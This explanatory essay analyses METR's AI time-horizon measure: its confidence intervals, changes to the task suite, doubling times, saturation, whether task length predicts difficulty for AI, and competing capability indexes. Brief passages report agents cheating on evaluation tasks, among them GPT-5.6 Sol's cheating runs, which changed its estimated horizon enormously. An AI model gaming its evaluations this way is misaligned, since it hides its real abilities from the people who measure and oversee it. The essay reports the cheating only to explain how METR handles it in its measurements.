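How much the low 50% threshold matters depends on how much harm a failure does. A programmer who can check the shop owner's database program in five minutes loses little time when half the attempts fail, but a 50% success rate is useless if nobody checks the program before it merges the records.

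### Confidence intervals

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each horizon. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means resampling its existing data to see how much the horizon varies. METR draws task families at random, and can draw the same family more than once. It then draws tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task. METR fits a new curve to each resulting dataset, which gives a new horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

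METR needs to resample task families and tasks as well as runs, because six runs on one task are not six independent pieces of evidence. When METR fits the curve, the formula treats them as independent. Nguyen and Fithian call this assumption "certainly wrong", though they add that the curve may still be right. If METR resampled only the runs, GPT-5's horizon would look far more certain than it is, because its results on most tasks are consistent.

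The intervals can be very wide. Lee reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is much further from the estimate than the lower end because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. When a random sample includes few of the long tasks it failed, few data points pull the curve down. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval was 5 to 40 hours with cheating counted as failure, and 13 to 11,400 hours with the cheating runs discarded.

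A shortage of tasks near the horizon contributes to the width. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original suite had human times of one to four hours, the range of the leading horizons in 2025. The curve uses every task, so a horizon in that range does not depend on those 14 alone. But the post's warning against drawing large conclusions from them is reasonable, especially for comparisons between two models with similar horizons.

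The intervals include only the uncertainty that resampling the same results can reveal. They don't account for errors in the human times or for different decisions by METR about cheating. Sol's estimate of more than 270 hours is far outside the interval of 5 to 40 hours, although both come from the same runs. A better scaffold could also raise the horizon by an amount the interval doesn't reflect.

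Resampling also cannot show what would happen with a different kind of task. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts that the horizon now measures something slightly different.

A mistake in METR's regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme, also affected its published horizons. METR corrected the mistake in March 2026. Earlier, Kwa and colleagues found that reasonable changes to the regularization or the task weights made little difference to the long-run trend.

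Much of the error in one agent's horizon also affects the others, because they all attempt the same tasks. If the suite's four-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, the estimate will be too high for every agent with a horizon near four hours. If two agents have horizons of four and six hours, their intervals could overlap heavily even though the second comes out ahead in almost every random sample. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the rate at which horizons grow than in the horizon of any one model.

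## What the measured horizons show and where the tests run out

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the leading 50% horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. That is nearly 11 doublings in six years, or about one every seven months. METR has since changed its tasks twice, and the published doubling time has fallen by almost half.

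### From one hour to sixteen

METR kept using the original suite for the rest of 2025, though it was running short of difficult tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the first horizons took people eight hours or less. Only 14 took eight hours or more.

In January 2026, METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. That brought the suite from 170 tasks to 228, 31 of them of eight hours or more. METR also moved its runs from Vivaria, software it had written itself, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Five of them show the pattern (95% intervals in brackets):

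| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min (4 to 16 min) | 3.6 min (1.6 to 7.5 min) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min (28 to 94 min) | 60 min (32 to 106 min) |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) |

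These values predate METR's March 2026 correction of its regularization, which is probably why Lee, writing in April, cites three hours for GPT-5.

The new software explains little of the change. When METR ran three models on the new suite with both programs, o3's horizon, for example, was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Most of the change came from the tasks and from chance variation between runs.

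On February 20, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 14.5 hours and an interval of 6 to 98 hours. The March correction lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. Lee points out that this was twice the figure for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released only two months earlier. But the corrected interval still ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the data are compatible with anything from no improvement over GPT-5.2 to a tenfold one. METR's David Rein wrote at the time that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

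Claude Mythos Preview followed on May 8 with a horizon of roughly 16 hours, according to Faster Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The same day, METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. The page also lacked horizons for some leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and METR says it can't promise to cover every important release.

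### Why the interval widens as the suite saturates

Only failures lower the fitted curve, so if an agent fails few tasks, the curve could cross 50% at almost any task length beyond the longest tested.

Suppose the hardest part of a suite is ten tasks of 16 hours each, and an agent's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of human time. If the agent solves five of the ten, its horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, is 16 hours. Solving six raises the horizon to about 26 hours, seven to 43, eight to 79, and nine to about 200. If it solves all ten, these tasks set no upper limit on its horizon. The steps are smaller below five, where four solved tasks give a horizon of 10 hours and three give 6.

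An agent that would solve 80% of such tasks in the long run could easily solve seven or nine in a sample of ten. Its estimated horizon would then be 43 or 200 hours, through luck in which tasks the evaluator happened to include. (METR's real fit also uses the shorter tasks and estimates the slope from the data, so the numbers would differ, but the lopsidedness would remain.)

Adding long tasks brought the upper limit closer to the estimate, but only for about one generation of models. With the original suite, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate, and Time Horizon 1.1 cut this to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, which METR added only weeks later, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate even after the March correction.

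Marcus objects that the suite is saturated only at the "arbitrary" 50% level, and that plenty of headroom remains at 80% success. This seems right. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, and METR has both successes and failures on tasks of that length. The 80% figures could therefore be more useful for comparing the strongest models. But the headroom is temporary. If the 80% horizon doubled every three and a half months, it would go from four hours to 16 in seven months.

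### The November 2026 update

METR published its next revision on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) address the saturation with a set of much longer tasks called TH2. They also report tests of judgement alongside the horizons, and models did worse on these tests than on coding.

The best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now have a horizon of about one human work week, and that horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information.

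That doubling time is about 110 days. METR's January estimate for models released since 2024 was 89 days, so the new headline figure is no evidence of a further speed-up on this measure. It isn't good evidence of a slowdown either, because the tasks changed between the two estimates. Quoted doubling times can also cover different periods. Newsroom America describes the original plot as showing a doubling every four months, but the March 2025 headline figure was seven months, and a figure near four months describes only the later models.

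The human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal also notes, and errors in them would affect the trend as well as the level of the horizon. The leading horizon grew from one hour in February 2025 to one work week, taken here as 40 hours, in November 2026. It doubled 5.3 times in 21 months, or about once every four months. If the estimates for the longest tasks are double the true times, the true horizon in November 2026 might be nearer 20 hours, and the doubling time would be almost five months.

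Capability indexes can be used to compare models when one suite has run out of hard tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, and Kinniment and colleagues model their own index, the METR capability index (MCI). An index can rank a new model above an old one without any human times, but its scores can't be converted to hours until someone works out how they correspond to horizons.

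Naam reports a rule of thumb, based on the models METR has measured, that five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, a model ten points above Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about 16 hours, compared with four for Mythos Preview. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar conversion from Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

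Todd's estimate is close to METR's work week, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because any conversion from index points to hours relies on the horizons METR has already published. It also extends the relation between points and hours to models beyond the range where METR trusted its suite. If that relation changes there, the hours will be wrong even though the index will still rank the models correctly.

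### Exponential growth and the alternatives

METR fits an exponential trend, in which the horizon grows by the same factor over equal periods. In the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues also tried linear and hyperbolic trends on models released since early 2019. METR reports that the exponential trend fit much better than either.

A linear trend adds the same number of minutes each month, so it can't fit a horizon that took four years to gain its first few minutes and now gains hours in a month.

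The horizon was a few hours in September 2025, so it had not followed a simple hyperbolic trend in which the doubling that ended in February 2025 took seven months. In a simple hyperbolic trend, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. After a seven-month doubling, the next would have taken three and a half months, the one after that less than two, and the horizon would have become infinite in September 2025.

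Milder forms of accelerating growth are much harder to rule out. Suppose the doubling time was seven months before February 2025, and each doubling since then had taken 15% less time than the one before. Five doublings would have taken 22 months, compared with 20 months at a steady four months each. METR's intervals are too wide to distinguish these two histories at present. The next two doublings would make the difference clearer, since they would take about five months on the accelerating curve and eight on the steady one.

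One well-known forecast, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, assumed much faster growth. Naam reports that by now it had agents completing software tasks that take people several months, on a scale like METR's. METR's measured figure is about a work week, which is well below that but well above the eight hours that doubling every seven months from February 2025 would have produced.

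Growth could also follow a logistic curve, which starts exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. METR rejects this fit because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because the early part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling. When the horizon is one hour, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours is growing at 99% of the exponential rate and one with a ceiling of 10,000 hours at 99.99%, a difference no benchmark could detect. At 40 hours, the curve with the 100-hour ceiling would have slowed to 60% of the exponential rate, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would have become six. The November figures make a ceiling that low unlikely but are compatible with one of a few thousand hours.

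### Did progress really speed up in 2024?

METR has published doubling times for three periods on both of its earlier suites. The doubling time for the whole period from 2019 is the same on both because METR reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
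| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon was already growing faster after 2024 on the original tasks, so METR's change of task suite can't explain the whole speed-up. On the original suite, the horizon doubled 1.9 times per year over the whole period and 3.4 times per year since 2024. On the new suite, it doubled 4.1 times per year since 2024. About two thirds of the increase from 1.9 to 4.1 therefore appears on the original suite.

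The remaining third shows how sensitive the trend is to the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones, which makes the line steeper. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about 21 months after the November 2023 version of GPT-4. On the original suite, GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's, a doubling every 5.2 months. On the new suite, it was 59 times as long, a doubling every 3.6 months. No other pair changed as much, but a new suite alone can produce a gap as large as the one between doubling times of five and four months.

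The overlap between the two intervals for models since 2023 offers limited reassurance because the two suites share 155 tasks. METR explains that each interval describes how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks. Results from suites that share tasks should agree more closely than results from two independent draws.

A broader worry is that METR's tasks happen to be the kind AI companies have concentrated on. *METR time horizons now 10x year* makes this point about coding, but accepts that the time horizons of recent models have doubled about every 3.5 months, which is more than tenfold growth per year. At the original doubling time of seven months, they would grow by a factor of 3.3 per year.

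Other measurements suggest that the speed-up is real but limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Epoch AI found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models arrived, so it could have missed a change.

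Some people now argue that progress has sped up again since late 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a November 2026 METR investigation of Anthropic, in which METR estimates that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is based on index scores, not time horizons, and includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi accepts that with public models alone, one could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. METR's public horizons are therefore good evidence that growth sped up around 2024, but much weaker evidence that it did so again.

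### From a work week to a month

The March 2025 paper extrapolated its trend to tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. It projected that agents would reach a 50% horizon of that length between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, they would take a little over four years, which gives a date in the middle of 2029.

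A 40-hour horizon in November 2026 is 2.1 doublings short of a month-long horizon. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach a month-long horizon in mid-2027. Even if growth returned to one doubling every seven months, they would reach it in early 2028, before the original range begins.

This argument depends on the current horizon being roughly right. METR's data provide a test of that, though mostly against estimated human times. A large error could still leave the conclusion mostly unchanged. An error by a factor of 2.3, the size ErnestScribbler considered, amounts to 1.2 doublings, which would mean a delay of about four months at the current pace.

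It also needs the growth to continue, and past data can only show how similar forecasts have turned out. So far, people who extended the trend have tended to guess too low. Early in 2026, when Opus 4.5 led with about five hours, a METR staff member forecast a leading horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and the forecaster had added a little in case growth had sped up. GPT-6 Astra passed 24 hours more than a month before the end of the year, although on a different set of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* included a projection in which growth slowed to a seven-month doubling by the end of 2026, and the November figures show no sign of that yet. These results don't explain why the horizon grows, so they can't show what would happen if, say, the companies' spending stopped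 rising.

Another assumption is that month-long tasks are hard for the same reasons as day-long tasks, only more so. The suite tests this only up to the length of its longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so multiplying human time by the same factor has not always added the same difficulty.

Finally, conclusions about real projects depend on the assumption that METR's self-contained tasks represent them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides some evidence on this, with estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research work. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

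METR's formula gives rough horizons from these rates, if 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes are used as representative times for the two groups. The 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October. It doubled every five months, which is not far from METR's pace, but its starting point was many times shorter than a work week.

The same calculation gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. These estimates require extending the curve well below two hours, but Naam also gets 16 minutes using OpenAI's fuller data, adjusted for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. Naam concludes from the slow growth at 80% that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what agents will be able to do. OpenAI's figures support that view for work that has to succeed four times out of five. At 50%, they suggest that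 the growth rate may carry over to real research better than the number of hours does.

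## Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

METR's time horizon measures AI capability only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Whether they are is a question of construct validity, which means whether a number measures what people take it to measure.

Tasks that take people longer are not always harder for AI. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of a calculator, which multiplies two long numbers as reliably as two short ones, although a person needs far more time for the long ones. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* lists tasks that are difficult in other ways, such as shovelling a canal across Mexico or persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, and expresses doubt that units of time can sensibly describe them all.

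Nguyen and Fithian divide the premise into two parts, predictiveness and comparability. Predictiveness means that the time a task takes a person helps predict whether an AI will succeed at it. It fails for the calculator, because knowing that a multiplication takes a person ten minutes doesn't help predict whether the calculator will get it right.

Comparability means that multiplying human time by the same factor adds the same difficulty anywhere on the scale. METR's tasks don't meet this condition. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

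### How well human time predicts success on METR's tasks

On METR's original suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. The figure fell to 51% when a commenter on *How to game the METR plot* removed the tasks that take people only seconds. A METR researcher replied that narrowing the range of task lengths always lowers this figure. If every task took 47 minutes, human time could not account for any of the variation.

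That reply seems right, because excluding the shortest tasks hardly changed the relationship between task length and success. Each doubling of human time lowered the average success rate by 7.2 percentage points with those tasks included and 7.6 without them. Still, about half the variation in success rate among the longer tasks comes from something other than their length.

### A curve in place of a straight line

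Nguyen and Fithian tested comparability by reanalysing METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They used item response theory, the method from educational testing that Liu and colleagues used to predict human times.

Because it estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties together, it can compare students who took different exams, as long as the exams have some questions or some students in common. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, every question separates strong students from weak ones equally sharply, and the formula is:

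log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

A student with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question with a difficulty of 0, a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1, and a 27% chance if it is 2. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match the students' answers. Questions that few students solve get high difficulties, and students who solve them get high abilities.

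METR's formula has the same form, with AI systems as the students. It also assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replace this straight-line relationship with a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others but never slopes downwards. They also let each task be harder or easier than the curve predicts, and let tasks in the same family share part of that difference.

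Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. If that stretch were completely flat, an agent that solved 49% of the tasks in it would have a horizon of less than two minutes, while a slightly better agent that solved 51% would have a horizon of more than 30 minutes, at least 15 times as long.

To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The curve predicted better than the baseline, a straight line with one slope for all agents, on all 12 measures they used.

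Most of the improvement came from agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the time of GPT-4. Some of these agents' new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest agents, the curve and the straight line give nearly the same predictions, so the correction matters more for the history of progress than for the latest horizons. Some of the growth in horizons around GPT-4's time took less improvement than the same growth would have taken earlier or later.

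Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it to human time. After they shifted and stretched the ability scale to fit METR's chart, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than METR's horizons matched Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. They explain that an agent's ability estimate depends on its results on every task, so one flat stretch has little effect on it. METR's chart is therefore a good record of ability on this suite, even where the number of minutes is wrong. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and the method did not build it in, because the calculation does not use release dates.

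They assume that METR's tasks represent real software work and that the human times are accurate. Their analysis covers only tasks of up to about 30 hours, and the longest tasks in METR's November 2026 update exceed that. They see no reason why the straight line must continue for longer tasks, and another flat stretch could make the horizon rise sharply after a small improvement.

### Other kinds of work

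METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. For science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the leading models' time horizons ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

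These figures are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, so METR estimated the times. Where a benchmark published only an overall score, METR couldn't tell how quickly success fell with task length, so it assumed the average slope from its own tasks. The study still shows that anyone reporting a horizon has to name the kind of work it covers. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

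Computer use can be hard for AI for reasons that have little to do with task length. *OSWorld*, which introduced one of the benchmarks in METR's study, reports that inaccurate mouse clicks were involved in 75% of the failures examined. Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), rates 76.3% of the tasks that take people more than two hours as hard for agents, compared with 57.4% of those that take 30 minutes to two hours and 44.4% of those that take less than 30 minutes. Human time does predict difficulty here, but many quick tasks are hard too, because agents have trouble seeing and manipulating what is on the screen.

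For questions about videos, METR found the relationship between length and difficulty too weak to calculate a horizon. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon at more than 1,000 minutes, which is a poor measure of its ability.

To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the relationship, METR then ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, a benchmark that records how much of each video a question concerns. Accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, but the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps than a question about a short one. Video length also differs from human time because people can skip through a long recording, and METR found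 no data on how long people take to answer. The result is therefore a reason not to substitute other measures of length for human time, but it doesn't show that human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

### A flat relationship across thousands of job tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence against task length predicting difficulty for AI in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. They chose tasks that are at least partly text-based and in which AI could save at least 10% of the time. Workers with relevant experience reported how long each task takes and rated the models' answers. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

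The models succeeded 60% of the time, and task length made little difference. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues applied the same analysis to METR's original data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 34%.

The fall is even steeper for a single agent on METR's tasks, at about 0.6 per doubling or 2.0 per tenfold increase. The 1.08 figure is probably lower because it combines weak and strong agents. The table converts each slope into the success rate of an agent that starts at 50%.

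| Tasks | After doubling the human time | After increasing it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, typical single agent | 35% | 12% |
| METR's tasks, as analysed by Mertens and colleagues | 42% | 25% |
| METR's minimum slope for a meaningful horizon | 44% | 30% |
| Job tasks, all models | 48% | 43% |
| Job tasks of healthcare practitioners | 49.5% | 48.5% |

The third row comes from METR's cross-domain study. METR considered the relationship too weak for a horizon to be meaningful if most models on a benchmark had slopes below 0.25 per doubling. The slopes for the job tasks are well below 0.25, even in personal care and service, the group of occupations with the steepest slope.

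In 11 of the 22 occupational groups, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between task length and success. Some of those groups are small (farming had only 175 ratings), so a real relationship could have gone undetected. But small sample size can't explain the result for healthcare practitioners, which rests on more than 5,000 ratings.

Doubling times are also misleading when success rates fall only slightly as tasks get longer. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's horizon. Yet over the same five quarters, success on tasks of about an hour and a half rose only from 60% to a little over 70%. By their estimate, doubling the task length lowers the success rate by about two percentage points, so a two-point improvement counts as a doubling. On METR's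 tasks, an agent with a 50% success rate would have to gain about 15 points to double its horizon. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

Very short tasks explain little of the gap between the paper's slope and METR's, since METR's slope was still 0.99 without them. Errors in the workers' time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain it, typically a factor of 5.5. The paper considers it more likely that the work itself differs, because METR's tasks have definite right answers and many job tasks don't.

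The subject of the work can't be the whole explanation, because computer and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29, almost the same as the overall figure. The form of the test may matter more. Each model received all the necessary information in one prompt and had to answer in at most 700 words, whereas METR's agents work through many steps in which an early mistake can ruin the result. A worker reading a short answer to a week-long task may also miss errors that an automatic test would catch. The flat slope is good evidence that METR's relationship doesn't hold for written answers in general, but weaker evidence about agents that have to carry out the work.

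### Time horizons for cybersecurity

Cybersecurity tasks are more like METR's. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has models find and exploit weaknesses in test systems, and measures the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with AISI's November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

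AISI couldn't determine by how much. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six in every run, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The human times for most of the tasks are also experts' estimates. AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and that it easily completes others that people find hard.

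The security firm Lyptus Research used METR's method with ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus found that the time horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about three hours in these tests, a quarter of METR's 12-hour estimate for the same model. Lyptus limited each task to two million tokens, which may account for part of the difference. The model's horizon in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its horizon in the other, although both organisations found that growth had sped up.

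### Fourteen tasks on public topics

*How to game the METR plot* argues that AI companies could raise their models' time horizons without making the models better in general. METR publishes descriptions of its tasks, and the 14 tasks with lengths near the leading horizons of 2025 are mostly about cybersecurity contests and machine learning. A company could train a model on similar problems, and one or two extra successes would lengthen the model's horizon significantly. The post notes that companies already train for these skills for other reasons, which could have the same effect. It doesn't accuse any company of gaming the measure deliberately.

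A lack of training could have the opposite effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training the model in hacking for safety reasons, according to the post.

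One commenter replied that the trend covers six years and that other datasets also show exponential growth. This is a good answer to the charge that 14 tasks produced the whole trend, but not to the point about training, because companies may have trained for the other tests too. METR says in its cross-domain study that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. The larger suite of January 2026 made the result depend less on those 14 tasks, but the subjects remained much the same.

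### Does the horizon add anything to plain accuracy?

The same post shows that overall accuracy is enough to reproduce METR's trend. It estimates each model's horizon from the share of tasks the model solved and one assumed, fixed slope, ignoring which tasks those were. The resulting horizons still grow exponentially.

A steady rise in accuracy produces exponential growth in the time horizon because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly across the doublings of human time. Suppose a suite runs from one minute to 1,024 minutes, which is ten doublings, with equally many tasks in each. An agent that solves 60% of them has a horizon of about 2^6, or 64 minutes. At 70%, the horizon is about 128 minutes. Each extra ten points of accuracy doubles the horizon.

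A METR researcher, speaking personally, agreed that this is roughly where the trend comes from, and showed that a differently shaped curve also gives exponential growth. The post's author then accepted that the choice of curve probably doesn't matter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) supports this. On a set of mathematical programming problems, METR's curve and one based on exponential decay ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons.

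Human time is still useful because it converts an accuracy score into hours, but the conversion works only if the agent mostly solves the shorter tasks and fails the longer ones. An agent that solved a random 60% of the tasks would get the same 64 minutes, even though its chance of success would be 60% at every length. Ruling that out requires the results for each task.

### Why no scale has equal steps

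Even if human time predicts difficulty perfectly, it may not show how much better one model is than another. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI capability can show this. That would require an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees adds as much heat as going from 20 to 30. Exam scores don't measure mathematical ability in this way. A student with six right answers out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one with four, but it doesn't follow that the first is 50% better.

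Lewis argues that each extra minute of time horizon can't represent the same gain in capability. METR's 50% horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every minute did represent the same gain, the 426-minute increase between these two versions would be a greater advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

Progress from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5 was about 13 doublings, and from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 it was 1.3. The latest step is therefore a tenth of all the earlier progress since GPT-2 if progress is counted in doublings, but nearly one and a half times as much if it is counted in hours. We can't tell from METR's measurements which description is right.

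Lewis favours a measure closer to the number of doublings. In psychological research, the time people need grows exponentially as a problem gets harder relative to their ability. A child might take weeks to learn enough to answer a mathematics question that a doctoral student answers in minutes, but few people would call the student thousands of times better at mathematics. If this pattern holds, the exponential growth on METR's chart may reflect how human working time increases with difficulty, and AI capability may be growing at a roughly steady rate.

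A METR researcher had already answered a similar argument in the comments on *How to game the METR plot*. The researcher argued that a complex task consists of several simpler ones, so working time should grow exponentially with complexity. An agent with twice the horizon also shouldn't feel twice as good to use. Its user steps in half as often, but each correction takes longer because there is more unfamiliar code to understand. The researcher guessed that doubling the horizon might make long projects go only about 1.2 times as fast. The researcher was defending the horizon as a measurement, but largely conceded Lewis's point that doubling the horizon does not double capability.

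Lewis offers another explanation for the apparent speed-up in 2024. METR's suite combines very short tasks, each a single action, with longer ones that require many steps. A small improvement on each step can greatly raise the chance of completing them all, so a model improving at a steady rate would appear to speed up once its progress depended on the longer tasks. If someone edits the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed, its 50% horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper. This odd result fits Lewis's explanation and shows that combining two kinds of task can distort the horizon, though it doesn't prove that the speed-up is an illusion.

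### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers far more kinds of test than METR's suite, but has no natural unit. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method uses the same item response formula as Liu and colleagues, but treats each benchmark as a single exam question. It gives each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a sharpness. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so the method relies on overlaps. If two models were tested on the same benchmark and one of them was also tested on a harder one, the results help place both benchmarks on one scale.

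The formula does not determine where zero falls or how large a point is, so Epoch AI sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model that scores 150 is not 15% more capable than one that scores 130. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Lewis objects that the formula itself creates these equal steps. On a benchmark with a sharpness of 1, it counts a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. A different formula would divide the scale differently, and the benchmark data give little basis for choosing between them. Lewis notes that a version with straight lines instead of S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well. Changing the formula would barely affect the order of the models, but it could change the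 size of the gaps between them.

The index may also share the distortion that Lewis suspects in METR's chart. Many reasoning benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, as companies began to release reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks from that period separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones. The speed-up in the ECI could therefore come partly from the new tests. If so, its agreement with METR's speed-up is weaker confirmation than it seems. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the speed-up could be real even if the new tests are sharper.

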